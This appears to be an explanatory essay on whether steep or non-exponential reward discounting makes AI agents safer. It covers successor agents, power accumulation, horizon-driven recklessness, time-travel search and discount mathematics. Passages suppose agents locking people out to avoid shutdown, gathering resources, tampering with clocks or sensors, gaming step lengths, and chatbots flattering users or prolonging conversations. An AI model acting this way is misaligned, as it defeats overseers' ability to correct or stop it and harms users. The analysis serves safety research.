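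An agent with good goals may become more dangerous as its horizon shrinks, until the horizon is too short for it to do anything very destructive. How short that is depends on how fast the agent can act. A highly capable agent might do great damage within hours, and even a horizon of a few seconds could be too long to be safe.

### A plan that stops after a thousand years

Critics object that an agent whose plans end after a thousand years would accept any later harm, even the galaxy exploding in year 1,001, in return for any earlier gain, however small. An agent that instead discounted exponentially at 10 per cent a year would at least refuse if the harm were more than about 6 × 10⁴⁵ times as large as the gain.

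One reply is that the agent may inherit some concern for the future from the people it serves. Suppose it wants people to live in the kind of world they want. In year 1,000, people won't want to live in a galaxy that will explode in a year. The explosion therefore makes year 1,000 worse, which gives the agent a reason to prevent it.

The same reply could apply to an agent that discounts at 90 per cent per second. Suppose people want to avoid some harm next week, and the agent loses a reward of w for every second in which that harm is on its way. Setting the harm in motion then reduces the agent's total discounted reward by about 1.11w. The agent compares this loss with the gain g, so the delay before the harm no longer matters.

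Whether the reply works depends on what the agent is rewarded for. If it is rewarded for people's contentment, it can hide the coming explosion from them or persuade them not to mind. It has to prevent the explosion only if its reward depends on whether people will really get the future they want. But then it has a reason to plan for events after the cut-off. A designer who wanted to prevent long plans therefore loses that protection, though this is no problem for one who only wanted a finite sum.

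The agent also inherits only as much concern for the future as people have. People in year 1,000 might care a great deal about the following year and very little about year 100,000. If nobody is alive at the cut-off, the agent has no one to inherit concern from.

### Successors without the discount

A steeply discounting agent might build a successor that plans for the long term. According to another commenter on *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*, an agent that writes AI systems doesn't care whether its successor discounts steeply, as long as the successor does the right things in its first five minutes. This holds for an agent whose discounting has a half-life of 30 seconds, because the first five minutes carry 99.9 per cent of its total weight. At a discount rate of 35 per cent an hour, they carry only 3.5 per cent, and the agent would care about roughly the first 16 hours.

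The agent might have a reason to prefer a patient successor, though its indifference alone doesn't make one likely. A design without a discount could be easier to write or to copy from existing code. A patient successor might also behave especially well at first so that people leave it running.

Trade could give a steeply discounting agent a stronger reason to build a long-lived successor. Suppose a robot cares only about how much laundry it folds in the next ten minutes, and a more patient agent nearby could help. The robot might build a successor that gathers resources for years and promise those resources to the other agent in return for help now. The robot gives up nothing it values by making this promise. The patient agent gains too, provided it trusts the successor to deliver the resources.

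A very steep discount rate makes these schemes less likely, because building a successor takes time. The danger is greater at milder rates, or when the agent can create a successor almost instantly by copying a file.

### Long plans made of short ones

An agent can also become powerful without ever planning far ahead. Suppose it has an amount of power p, such as the number of machines it controls, and that

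growth of power per hour = k × p

paperclips made per hour = a × p

If the agent can make paperclips and gain power at full speed at the same time, it gives up no paperclips by gaining power. Each short plan then leaves it better equipped for the next, so its power grows exponentially whatever its discount rate, and it ends up as powerful as a patient agent would.

Usually, gaining power takes some effort away from production. Suppose it reduces output by a share ε. Let h be the agent's half-life and D the time in which its power doubles, and let ρ = ln 2/h, so that the weight of a reward falls as e^(−ρt). Producing forever without growing is worth ap/ρ. Growing while producing a little less is worth a(1−ε)p/(ρ−k), provided that k is smaller than ρ. The second value is larger when ε < k/ρ, which is the same as

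ε < h/D

An agent that discounts at 35 per cent an hour will give up as much as 6.7 per cent of its output if that lets it double its power every day. After 30 days, its power will have grown a billionfold. An agent that discounts at 90 per cent a second would give up at most 3.5 millionths of its output for the same growth.

In practice, an agent's growth would run into limits, such as a shortage of machines to take over, and people might notice if it expanded openly. Steep discounting still discourages a takeover that requires months of good behaviour first.

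The short-term power that an impatient agent gathers may be of little use later. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that at γ = 0, an agent gains the most power by moving to the state from which it can reach the most states in one step. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that the rewards of different states are independent draws from the same distribution. An agent could reach a state with many immediate options and find that all of them are dead ends.

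Some kinds of power pay off even within a short horizon. Suppose the laundry robot could spend two of its ten minutes making sure that nobody switches it off. It would lose a fifth of its working time, which is worthwhile if it estimates more than a 20 per cent chance that somebody would otherwise switch it off at the start. The robot's protective measures, such as locking people out of the room, may stay in effect after the ten minutes are over.

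A series of short-lived agents can also produce long plans. Suppose the owner of a trading program runs a new copy each day and judges it by that day's profit. A copy can spend 1 today to prepare a trade that earns 3 tomorrow. A program that always does this makes a profit of 2 a day after the first day, while one that never does makes nothing. An owner who keeps the program with the best average daily profit therefore selects the one that prepares for tomorrow.

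Selection favours the program that prepares trades, whether or not any copy cares about tomorrow. On a single day, a copy could do better by collecting yesterday's 3 and spending nothing, and a copy that reasons about its own profit may do so. But if every copy follows that program, the next day's copy will find nothing to collect.

### Larger risks near the end of the horizon

A short horizon can also make an agent reckless, because it has less future to lose. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent with a budget. Each action has several possible outcomes, and the reward from each outcome adds to the budget or reduces it. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. The agent maximises its total reward over T steps without discounting. Its value at each step is

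expected reward now, with losses capped at the budget + expected value of the remaining steps if it survives

The cap encourages risk, because the agent loses nothing more once its budget is gone. The second term encourages caution, since an agent that runs out of budget gets no later rewards. A longer horizon makes the second term larger.

One example is an AI assistant whose budget is a person's accumulated satisfaction. A satisfied response adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20, and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The person ends the conversation when the budget reaches zero. The assistant can respond in three ways. The last column assumes a budget of 10 and one step left.

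| Action | Possible outcomes | Expected reward | With losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average, but with one step left the assistant chooses the extreme one. It ignores 90 of the 100 points of possible loss because the conversation will be over by then. With a long horizon and a low budget, it asks for more detail until it has built up enough satisfaction to risk the moderate answer. According to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, it stops choosing the risky action at a horizon somewhere between T = 100 and T = 200. Caution needs a horizon this long because asking for detail raises the budget slowly. Starting from a budget of 1, two successful extreme answers raise it to 21, while asking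 for detail takes 20 steps to get there.

Designers may shorten an agent's horizon, deliberately or to save computing time, and the agent may then take risks that a person who relies on it and has a longer horizon would reject. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate how many steps designers would have to add to the horizon before a safer action became the best one. The number is roughly proportional to the value the agent already expects, divided by the difference between the safer and riskier actions' chances of survival, so the horizon has to be much longer if the safer action is only slightly safer.

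Increasing the penalty for a disaster doesn't help. With a budget of 10, the assistant treats a loss of 100 and a loss of 1,000 the same. Designers can instead reward an outcome that the dangerous action never produces. In the example with one step left, adding more than 8 to the reward for a neutral response makes asking for detail the best choice. This requires a safe action that shares no outcomes with the dangerous one, and many problems have no such action.

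The model uses a fixed number of steps, but discounting has a similar effect because it reduces the value of surviving. In another of the paper's examples, a player with a budget of 1 can choose a silver coin that always pays 1 or a gold coin that is equally likely to win or lose 10. Suppose the game has no fixed end and the player discounts by γ per round. Always choosing silver is worth 1/(1−γ). Choosing gold once and then silver is worth 4.5 + 0.5γ/(1−γ), which is higher when γ is below 0.875. A player with a half-life shorter than about five rounds therefore starts with the gold coin, even though it has a 50 per cent chance of ending the game.

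Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models. With ten rounds to play, all five started with silver. With three rounds, gold is the better first choice, with an expected final budget of 6.88 against 6.50 for silver. The three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) chose gold when the prompt allowed them to think as much as they needed, but silver when they were told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning also chose silver.

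The researchers present this as a qualitative check. It shows that these models could find the reckless strategy when the prompt stated a short horizon, but not that they would take such risks in real work. Some of the reasoning was faulty. In the ten-round game, Gemini's calculation deducted the full 10 for a loss in the last round, even from a player who had less than 10 to lose. The theory assumes a perfectly rational agent with a single resource and known probabilities.

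### When the feedback ends before the harm

Training can leave harm for later even when γ is 1. Developers often reward chatbots for responses that people like immediately. If a response does harm months later and no rating records it, that harm is missing from the sum of rewards, so no choice of γ can give it weight.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that short-term ratings reward chatbots for saving people effort and agreeing with them, although both can be harmful over time. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise, and evidence that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair relationships after a conflict.

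The paper reviews other research, so it does not measure how much of this harm comes from training on ratings. Denton and colleagues say that other causes contribute and that some long-term effects are good. For example, practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make a person more confident in the real one.

Developers use immediate ratings partly because later effects are hard to measure. *Position* (2026) describes this as a credit-assignment problem, meaning it is hard to tell which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. Feedback becomes rarer and noisier as the horizon grows, and training is driven by whichever signals are plentiful. The paper mentions a user who asked a chatbot for sanity checks and admitted to growing stress. Instead of slowing down, the chatbot worked these requests into the story they were building together. A reward for each turn favours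 prolonging such a conversation and keeping it pleasant.

Collecting feedback over a longer period does not necessarily solve the problem. Denton and colleagues compare chatbots with recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online. Early recommender systems maximised clicks and likes. Platforms later moved to longer-term measures, mostly whether people kept coming back. People addicted to a platform also keep coming back, so maximising this measure can make addiction worse.

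## Why might a discounting agent search for time travel or tamper with its clock?

A steep discount rate makes an agent care less about later rewards and harms, but it can also give the agent a reason to change when they come. If a reward's weight depends on its date, the agent gains by making that date earlier. Usually that just means working faster, but the agent might also gain by travelling into the past or by setting back the clock that supplies the date. For penalties, the agent gains by making the date later.

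### The argument from Shulman to Armstrong

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, reported that Carl Shulman had argued in conversation that an AI that discounts at 5 per cent a year would have an almost unlimited incentive to use all its resources to attempt time travel, for instance by searching for wormholes that lead into the past. Yudkowsky used the argument against discounting in general. At that rate, saving one person from being burned at the stake in 1600 counts as much as saving about 1.2 billion people in 2008, and hardly anyone values lives that way.

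Stuart Armstrong made the argument more precise in a 2015 forum post, *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*. He supposes a 0.1 per cent chance that time travel is possible and an agent that discounts at 10 per cent a year. After about 70 years, a reward counts for roughly a thousandth of what it would have at the start. From then on, he argues, the agent does best to look for a way to travel back and do its work in the past.

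### When searching becomes the better choice

Suppose that a reward at time t after the agent's start has a weight of (1 − d)^t, where d is the discount rate. Let V be the value of the agent's ordinary work, counted from the start. If the agent's opportunities stay the same, the work that remains at time t is worth V(1 − d)^t. The agent could instead put all its resources into a search that succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, the agent returns to its starting date and earns V there. Searching is better than working forever when

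pV > V(1 − d)^t

V cancels, and taking logarithms gives the time at which the search becomes better:

t = ln(1/p) / −ln(1 − d)

| Chance that the search succeeds | 10 per cent a year | 35 per cent an hour | 90 per cent a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 44 years | 11 hours | 2 seconds |
| 0.1 per cent | 66 years | 16 hours | 3 seconds |
| One in a billion | 197 years | 48 hours | 9 seconds |
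| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2,185 years | 22 days | 100 seconds |

The advantage keeps growing after that point. At 10 per cent a year, the work remaining after a century is worth 0.0027 per cent of V, and a search with a 0.1 per cent chance of success is worth 38 times as much.

A discounting agent normally rejects slow plans, but a search for time travel doesn't lose value by taking longer. If the agent returns to its starting date, its rewards there have full weight, whether the search took a day or a thousand years. Within seconds of starting, an agent that discounts at 90 per cent per second could therefore have a reason to plan for centuries. It would want to get resources for the search and avoid being shut down, the same motives a steep discount rate was supposed to remove.

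The formula leaves out the option of working a little longer and searching later. If waiting never lowers the chance of success, this is always better than searching now, because the agent collects extra reward without reducing the prize. The agent therefore never starts searching, just as Hutter's waiting agent never collects its payment.

A small risk of destruction is enough to end the waiting. Suppose the agent faces a constant risk λ per unit of time, and let ρ = −ln(1 − d). Each moment of further work brings a reward with weight e^(−ρt) but risks losing the chance to search. The agent should begin when

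t = ln((ρ + λ)/(pλ)) / ρ

With p at 0.1 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of destruction each year, an agent that discounts at 10 per cent a year begins after 89 years instead of 66. An agent that discounts at 90 per cent per second begins after 12 seconds instead of 3, even with a 10 per cent chance of destruction each year.

Armstrong points out that this behaviour is time-consistent. At the start, the agent wants its later self to search, because that self has almost nothing to lose. The agent therefore has no reason to remove the plan from its program.

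### What the argument assumes

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The weight depends on the date in the outside world. If it depended on how long the agent had been running, the first reward after a trip to the past would have the same low weight as the next reward at home.
- The agent can get back to its start, or close to it. A ten-year trip at 10 per cent a year multiplies a reward's weight by only 2.9, so it is worth giving up all other work for such a trip only if the chance of success is above 35 per cent.
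- Rewards earned on the second visit add to the total. If history can't change and the agent already knows every reward that anyone earned at the start, a search can't add to them.
- Searching takes all the agent's resources. If it took only 1 per cent of them, an agent with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and a p of 0.1 per cent would find it worthwhile after 22 years.

A commenter on Armstrong's post raises a problem with the third assumption. If the agent arrives in an alternate past that has no effect on the world it left, its builders get nothing. The agent would still go if its utility function counted the rewards there.

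### Why weights before the start make the search begin at once

The weights in the formula begin when the agent starts running, so the agent would gain little by travelling back to that point until it has been running for some time. In Shulman's version, the weights extend into the past, and each year before the present counts more than the year after it.

Travelling back D years multiplies a reward's weight by 1/(1 − d)^D, where d is the annual discount rate, so searching for time travel is worthwhile whenever the probability of success, p, is greater than (1 − d)^D. If p is 0.1 per cent and d is 10 per cent, a trip of more than 66 years is long enough. An agent whose weights begin when it starts running can't gain from a trip that long until it is 66 years old, but one whose weights extend further back can gain on its first day.

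The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so a reward shortly after the big bang would count about 10^630,000,000 times as much as one today. Almost any probability of success above zero would justify searching for time travel. If the agent gave some probability to an infinitely old universe, its expected utility could become infinite, which the discount was meant to prevent.

### Weights fixed by date and weights that start from now

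A designer can avoid these weights on the past without changing how the agent values the future. The designer can restart the discount at every step, so that a reward now always has a weight of 1 and the agent ignores past rewards, instead of fixing each reward's weight permanently by its date. The table compares rewards on four dates for an agent that has run for 50 years and discounts at 10 per cent a year, with each weight given as a multiple of the weight on a reward now.

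| How the designer writes the weights | 50 years before the start | At the start | Now | A year from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by date, with no beginning | 37,600 | 194 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Fixed by date, beginning at the start | 0 | 194 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Counted from now onward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last two columns are the same in every row, and this holds for all later dates. The three rules therefore lead to different choices only if the agent thinks it might be able to change the past.

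Lattimore and Hutter prove a general version of this point for agents that may use a new list of weights at every age. Such an agent is certain to stick to its plans in every environment exactly when, at each age k, its weights for dates from k onward are a constant multiple of its original weights for those dates. The theorem puts no condition on the weights for earlier dates, which Lattimore and Hutter call "unimportant" because the sum they use for total reward counts every past reward as zero.

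The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning also assumes that an agent cannot change the past. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) defines an environment as something that gives the probabilities of the agent's perceptions, and requires that an action have no effect on earlier perceptions, which Hutter called the chronological condition. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) expresses the same condition by requiring that if two sequences of actions are the same up to time t, the perceptions up to time t have the same probabilities under both. An agent built on this definition assigns zero probability to changing rewards it has already received.

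Time in this framework is a count of the agent's own steps. If such an agent travelled to 1600, its first reward there would come at its next step and be discounted like any other next-step reward. The discount would therefore give the agent no reason to make the trip.

The time travel argument therefore applies to an agent whose utility function refers to dates in the world, such as one that values paperclips by the year they are made. For such agents, Armstrong proposes replacing the weights on the past with much smaller ones as time goes on.

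### How likely would time travel have to be?

The most common reply to Armstrong is that the probability of time travel is far below 0.1 per cent. One commenter thinks that figure is too high by hundreds of orders of magnitude and rounds the probability to zero. Another participant reports that the researcher Anders Sandberg's first estimate was 1 per cent.

There is some evidence against time travel. If people will one day be able to travel back to us, it's odd that nobody has met them. Positive interest rates are also evidence, since time travellers could deposit money in the past and collect the interest now, and enough of them doing this would push rates down to zero.

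But the exact probability matters little unless it is zero. Making success ten times less likely delays the search by 22 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, by 5.3 hours at 35 per cent an hour, and by one second at 90 per cent per second. With a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰, the search would start after about 6,600 years at the first rate and after five minutes at the last. Even at that probability, an agent with a very steep rate would start searching on any ordinary day, while one with a mild rate would not start within a normal working life.

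A stronger objection is that p should be the chance that searching gets the agent into the past, which is much smaller than the chance that physics allows time travel. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that physics allows it, and a one-in-a-million chance that the agent would then find a way, p is one in a billion. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the search is then worthwhile after 197 years instead of 66.

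The search for time travel also need not involve much physics. Another commenter on *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* argues that even if the discovery would be immensely valuable, an extra hour of studying physics may not be, because something else could bring the discovery closer. This makes a frantic search for wormholes less likely, but the agent might first gather resources and protect itself, and both can be dangerous to people.

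A third objection is that the case resembles Pascal's mugging, in which an agent hands over its wallet in return for an improbable promise of a huge reward. In both cases, the possible payoff is so large that it outweighs its tiny probability. Someone who thinks the agent should keep its wallet might also think it should ignore time travel.

Armstrong's case differs from Pascal's mugging in two ways. First, the mugger can respond to the agent's doubts by naming a larger reward, while the length of the past does not depend on what the agent believes. Second, the reward in Armstrong's case does not have to be large. If the discount weights begin at the agent's start, a successful search is worth at most V, which is finite, but the agent still chooses to search because everything else it could do has become nearly worthless. Bounding the utility function, the usual defence against the mugger,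 therefore doesn't necessarily prevent the search, since a discounted sum of bounded rewards is already bounded.

An agent without a discount could also want a time machine. For example, an agent that wants as much money as possible a year from now could take a small sum back 408 years, invest it at 5 per cent a year, and end up with more than 400 million times as much. This agent wants to go back because the extra time lets it produce more, whereas a discounting agent may want to go back even if it would produce no more than it does now.

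Removing the discount would remove an agent's motive to seek an earlier date, but the agent might still pursue other improbable projects. An agent that gives equal weight to all times might, for example, become obsessed with escaping the universe before it becomes too cold to support life.

### Setting the clock back

Changing a clock is much easier than travelling in time. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*, the post that proposes a discount rate of 35 per cent an hour, warns that the AI would by default take control of its clock and set it to minus infinity. Its author claims no expertise in the field and reports no experiment, and the arithmetic supports the warning only for an agent whose utility function uses the clock's reading.

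Suppose each reward has a weight of 0.65^c, where c is the clock's reading in hours when the reward arrives. Setting the clock back by an hour raises the weight of every later reward by 54 per cent, and setting it back by a day raises it about 31,000-fold. An earlier setting is always better, but if the clock has an earliest reading, as digital clocks do, the agent does best to set it to that reading and stop it there.

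A stopped clock gives all later rewards the same weight, so the agent no longer discounts. This undoes both reasons for the discount, because an endless sum of rewards may become infinite and long plans become worthwhile again.

Steep discounting does little to prevent clock tampering, because the agent can set the clock back by more than the time it spent tampering. Suppose an agent that discounts at 90 per cent per second needs an hour to break into its clock, and then sets it back by two hours. The clock now shows a time one hour before the break-in began, so an immediate reward has 10³⁶⁰⁰ times the weight of a reward received when the break-in began. The agent gives up only the rewards it could have earned during the break-in.

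Measuring the discount from the present removes the incentive to travel back to the agent's start, but the agent can still gain by tampering with its clock. Under this scheme, a reward's weight depends on the difference between the clock's reading now and its reading when the reward arrives. If the agent stops the clock, that difference is zero for every later reward, so none of them is discounted.

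An agent whose utility function refers to real time would gain nothing by changing the clock. For this agent, the clock is only evidence of what time it is, and a wrong reading would lead it to make worse choices. It would have a reason to keep the clock accurate and to stop others from interfering with it.

The two agents might be indistinguishable in training. As long as nobody tampers with the clock, it shows the real time, so both agents behave alike and earn the same rewards. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues' boxed agent could not tell whether its reward was the number the operator entered or the number in the computer's memory.

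A deadline can also give an agent a reason to tamper with its clock. The oracle in *Can time preferences make AI safe?* gets no utility after a set time. If a clock reading determines when that time has come, the oracle could stop the clock a minute before the deadline and keep getting utility indefinitely.

The post suggests two ways to give the oracle a sense of time. One is to find a process inside the AI model that keeps pace with real time, but an AI that could change how it computes might be able to slow that process down. The other is to use a clock based on radioactive decay. The AI can't slow the decay, but it might be able to interfere with the detector. If it blocked nine out of ten particles, the clock would count ten seconds as one.

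### Discounting by the second or by the step

An agent can also change when its rewards arrive without tampering with a clock, and how it does so depends on the unit of time used for discounting. If that unit is seconds, the agent gains by computing faster. At a discount rate of 90 per cent per second, an answer after half a second has 3.2 times the weight of an answer after a full second. The agent would therefore prefer a 29 per cent chance of being right after half a second to a 90 per cent chance after a full second. It would also gain from faster computers, if it could get them almost immediately. At a rate of 10 per cent a year, saving an hour adds only about 0.001 per cent to a reward's weight, so the agent has little reason to hurry.

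If the discount counts steps, the agent gains by taking fewer of them, however long each one lasts. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) sets out both kinds of discount for a controller whose decisions come at irregular intervals. Suppose that N short sub-steps pass before the next decision, and let V′ be the value of the situation at that decision. Discounting by elapsed time gives

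V = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(N−1) r_(N−1) + γ^N V′

and discounting once per decision gives

V = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(N−1) + γV′

Suppose a controller earns a reward of 1 in every sub-step and γ is 0.9. Its discounted total is 10 if it discounts by elapsed time, however often it makes decisions. If it instead discounts once per decision, the total is 10 when it decides at every sub-step and 100 when it decides at every tenth. A controller that discounts per decision and can choose its own timing would therefore prefer the longer interval, even if that cut its reward per sub-step by almost 90 per cent.

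Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, let an agent choose how long each of its actions lasts. The agent steers a simulated space shuttle gliding back to Earth and gets its reward only at the end of the flight. If a flight takes H steps, the discount multiplies the reward by γ^(H−1). When two flights end with the same reward, the one with fewer steps is worth more, so the agent has a reason to choose longer actions.

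The trained agents could choose actions lasting 2 to 30 seconds. They mostly chose long ones, and used shorter ones where they had to adjust the path precisely, such as near the end. Williams and colleagues welcome the preference for long actions because they expose the agent to a wider range of situations during training.

Their discount was mild (γ = 0.9999). On a flight of 2,000 seconds, for example, changing every action from 2 seconds to 30 would raise the discounted reward by about 10 per cent. They didn't train an agent without a discount for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the preference came from discounting.

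The length of a step also matters for the safety proposals. Suppose an agent has a γ of 0.1 per step and can, in a single action, start a program and wait until it finishes. A program that spends a year seizing resources then takes only one step, so its result still has a weight of 0.1. To prevent long plans, a designer has to limit how long a step can last or discount by real time.

The same applies to the language models that Ayoub and colleagues trained with a discount on each token of reasoning. If such a model could run other software, it would lose nothing under this discount by starting a program that took hours, provided it used few tokens.

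An agent that discounts by the step may even gain by running more slowly. Suppose it has a γ of 0.99 and is waiting for a reward that will arrive in a minute whatever it does. The reward has a weight of 0.0024 if the agent runs at ten steps a second, but 0.55 if it runs at one step a second. The agent would gain more by switching itself off until the reward arrives.

Discounting by elapsed time removes the advantage of long steps, but the agent's choices still affect the discount. In *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022), a policy chooses how long each action lasts. The discount between two decisions depends on that length, so the policy in effect chooses the discount factor at each step. This is harmless as long as the discount matches the time that has actually passed.

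A common way of writing the discounted sum of rewards does not fully account for elapsed time. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the first reward after an action usually gets full weight, however long the agent waited for it. In their example, rewards lose 75 per cent of their value each second, so a reward that comes one second after the action should have a weight of 0.25, but it gets a weight of 1. An agent that could lengthen its time steps could exploit this. They correct the sum by starting the discount at the moment of the action.

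They tested the correction on a simulated robot arm whose steps varied randomly around 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds, with a 1 per cent chance of a step lasting about a second. With both versions properly tuned, the corrected one never did worse than the uncorrected one and sometimes did much better, especially with longer steps. If all steps are equally long, the correction multiplies every weight by the same number and so doesn't change the agent's choices. The arm could not choose the length of its steps, so the experiment tested how well it learned and not whether it would exploit the error.

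### How step length affects learning

Engineers choose the length of a step for most learning systems, and the choice can change what the system learns. With the same γ, shorter steps make the agent more short-sighted.

Even when the discount per second is held constant, very short time steps can cause problems for systems that learn by estimating the value of each possible action and choosing the highest. If an action lasts only a thousandth of a second, even a bad one barely changes the total reward, because the agent can correct it almost immediately. The differences in value between actions become smaller than the errors in the estimates, so the system can no longer reliably pick the best action. In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) found that standard methods of this kind failed with very short steps, even with γ adjusted.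 Their own method divides the differences by the length of a step so that they don't vanish.

In *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2023) used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to train a simulated arm to reach for a target, with time steps ranging from 4 to 64 milliseconds. With standard settings, the arm failed to learn at 4-millisecond steps. A γ of 0.99 discounts reward by 47 per cent per second with 16-millisecond steps and 92 per cent per second with 4-millisecond steps, so short-sightedness might seem to explain the failure.

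That explanation turned out to be wrong, or at least incomplete. When Farrahi and Mahmood raised γ for the shorter steps to keep the discount per second the same, the arm did worse. They suggest that the larger number of steps made the learning signal noisier. The arm did better when they let it collect more steps before each update, so that every update covered the same amount of real time. They therefore recommend leaving γ at 0.99 for the short steps, despite the resulting discount rate of 92 per cent per second. Each attempt lasted only 2.4 seconds, so the arm had no distant rewards to neglect.

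Other engineers have done better by fixing the horizon in physical time. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026) describes a controller for a simulated engine. In one set-up, γ varies with step length so that the quasi-horizon always covers 10 units of simulated time. γ is 0.9 for steps of 1 unit and 0.99 for steps of 0.1 units. The controller learned better this way than with a fixed γ. A longer horizon also has a drawback, because more actions could be responsible for any given reward.

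In *RoboPianist* (2023), simulated robot hands learned to play the piano. They played best at 20 steps a second and much worse at 100. On a fast piece, *Für Elise*, the discount factor made a large difference, though any value from 0.84 to 0.92 worked about equally well. At 20 steps a second, those values correspond to discount rates of 81 to 97 per cent per second. The hands learned well with rates about as steep as the steepest in the safety proposals, but on a task where each note comes soon after the movement that produces it.

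## What happens when the discount is not exponential?

Many people choose 110 dollars in 31 days over 100 dollars in 30 days. If they can choose again 30 days later, when they could have the 100 dollars immediately or the 110 the next day, they take the 100. Lattimore and Hutter cite this preference reversal from a 1994 psychology study and point out that a rational agent would behave the same way if its discount had the wrong shape.

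Hyperbolic discounting, one non-exponential form, gives a reward after a delay of t the weight 1/(1 + κt). Suppose κ is 0.2 per day. On day 0, the agent values 110 dollars on day 31 at 15.28 dollars and 100 dollars on day 30 at 14.29 dollars, so it plans to wait for the 110. On day 25, it values both at 50 dollars. On day 30, it values the 110 dollars at 91.67 dollars, so it takes the 100 instead.

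An exponential agent never reverses like this, because each extra day of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same γ. It chooses the 110 dollars both times if its daily γ is above 0.909, and the 100 dollars both times if its γ is lower.

Hyperbolic weights also add up to infinity, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, so an endless sum of rewards can still be infinite. Raising 1 + κt to a power slightly above 1 makes the sum of the weights finite but doesn't prevent the reversals.

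A hyperbolic discount would also fail to prevent long plans, however steeply it begins. With κ = 9 per second, a reward loses 90 per cent of its weight in the first second, but a reward a minute away still has a weight of 0.0018. Under an exponential discount that starts equally steeply, its weight would be 10⁻⁶⁰. A hyperbolic agent will wait for a reward G times as large as an immediate one if the delay is shorter than (G − 1)/κ. For the paperclip maker's takeover, worth 6 × 10²⁶ times as much as the theft, that limit is about 2 × 10¹⁸ years, compared with 27 seconds under the exponential discount.

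### Which discounts keep an agent to its plans?

An agent is time-consistent if it still wants to follow its earlier plan when the time comes to act. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that, among discounts that depend solely on the delay, the exponential is the only one that makes an agent time-consistent.

Let w(t) be the weight of a reward after a delay of t steps. When one step passes, a reward's weight changes from w(t+1) to w(t). The agent's ranking of its options is guaranteed to stay the same only if this change multiplies every weight by the same number. If we call that number 1/γ, then w(t+1) = γw(t) for every t, so w(t) = γᵗw(0), which is exponential discounting.

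Lattimore and Hutter's theorem extends this to agents whose discount weights change with age. Such an agent keeps its plans if and only if its weights for future dates remain a constant multiple of the original ones. The "if" direction is easy to prove, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the agent ranks policies.

For the other half, they construct an environment with a single decision, between a reward at an earlier date and another at a later date. Suppose the agent's original weights for the two dates are 0.5 and 0.4. A reward of 0.4 at the earlier date and one of 0.5 at the later date are then both worth 0.2. If the later reward is 0.51 instead, the agent originally plans to take it, since 0.204 is more than 0.2. But if the weights have changed to 0.9 and 0.6 by the time it chooses, their ratio is different, and the agent takes the earlier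 reward, since 0.36 is more than 0.306. A time-consistent agent must therefore keep the same ratio between its weights for every pair of dates, and comparing overlapping pairs shows that all the weights must change by the same multiple.

A hyperbolic curve therefore causes reversals only when the agent restarts it at every step. An agent that assigns hyperbolic weights to calendar dates on its first day, and keeps them, never changes its plans.

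Uncertainty about risk can produce a hyperbolic curve without reversals. Suppose an agent has no time preference but faces a constant risk of an early end, and it doesn't know how large the risk is. If its beliefs about the risk follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, its chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + κt). With κ = 0.2 per day, it makes the same plan to wait for the 110 dollars. Surviving for 30 days is evidence that the risk is low, so the agent lowers its estimate to 0.029 per day. On day 30 it values the 110 dollars at 106.94 and sticks to its plan.

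Lattimore and Hutter also measure how much harm a small inconsistency can do. They define regret as the value, judged by its original weights, that an agent loses by changing its plans. This regret is at most roughly the sum of the differences between the lists of weights the agent uses at different ages. An agent therefore loses little from rounding errors in an exponential discount or from ignoring all rewards beyond a sufficiently distant step.

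Many small differences can still add up. In one of their examples, the agent gives no weight to the current step and the same small weight, say 0.001, to each later step up to step 1,000. At any step it can start collecting a reward of almost 1 per step, or wait one step for a slightly higher rate. Waiting forfeits only the current step's reward, which has no weight, so the agent keeps waiting. It ends up with about one step's reward instead of nearly a thousand, although the list of weights it uses changes by only 0.001 from each step to the next.

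### A sliding window and a fixed end date

Lattimore and Hutter's main example uses the rewards of Hutter's waiting agent, which postpones its reward forever if it doesn't discount. The agent can stop at any step t and collect a single reward of (t+1)/(t+2), which is 1/2 at step 0, 2/3 at step 1 and 3/4 at step 2.

An agent that gives full weight to the current and next steps and none to later ones also postpones forever and earns nothing. The cause is time inconsistency, as the agent abandons its plan at every step.

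An exponential agent picks the step with the highest discounted reward and keeps to it. The table gives the value of each plan at the start.

| Step at which the agent stops | Reward | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.608 | 0.008 |
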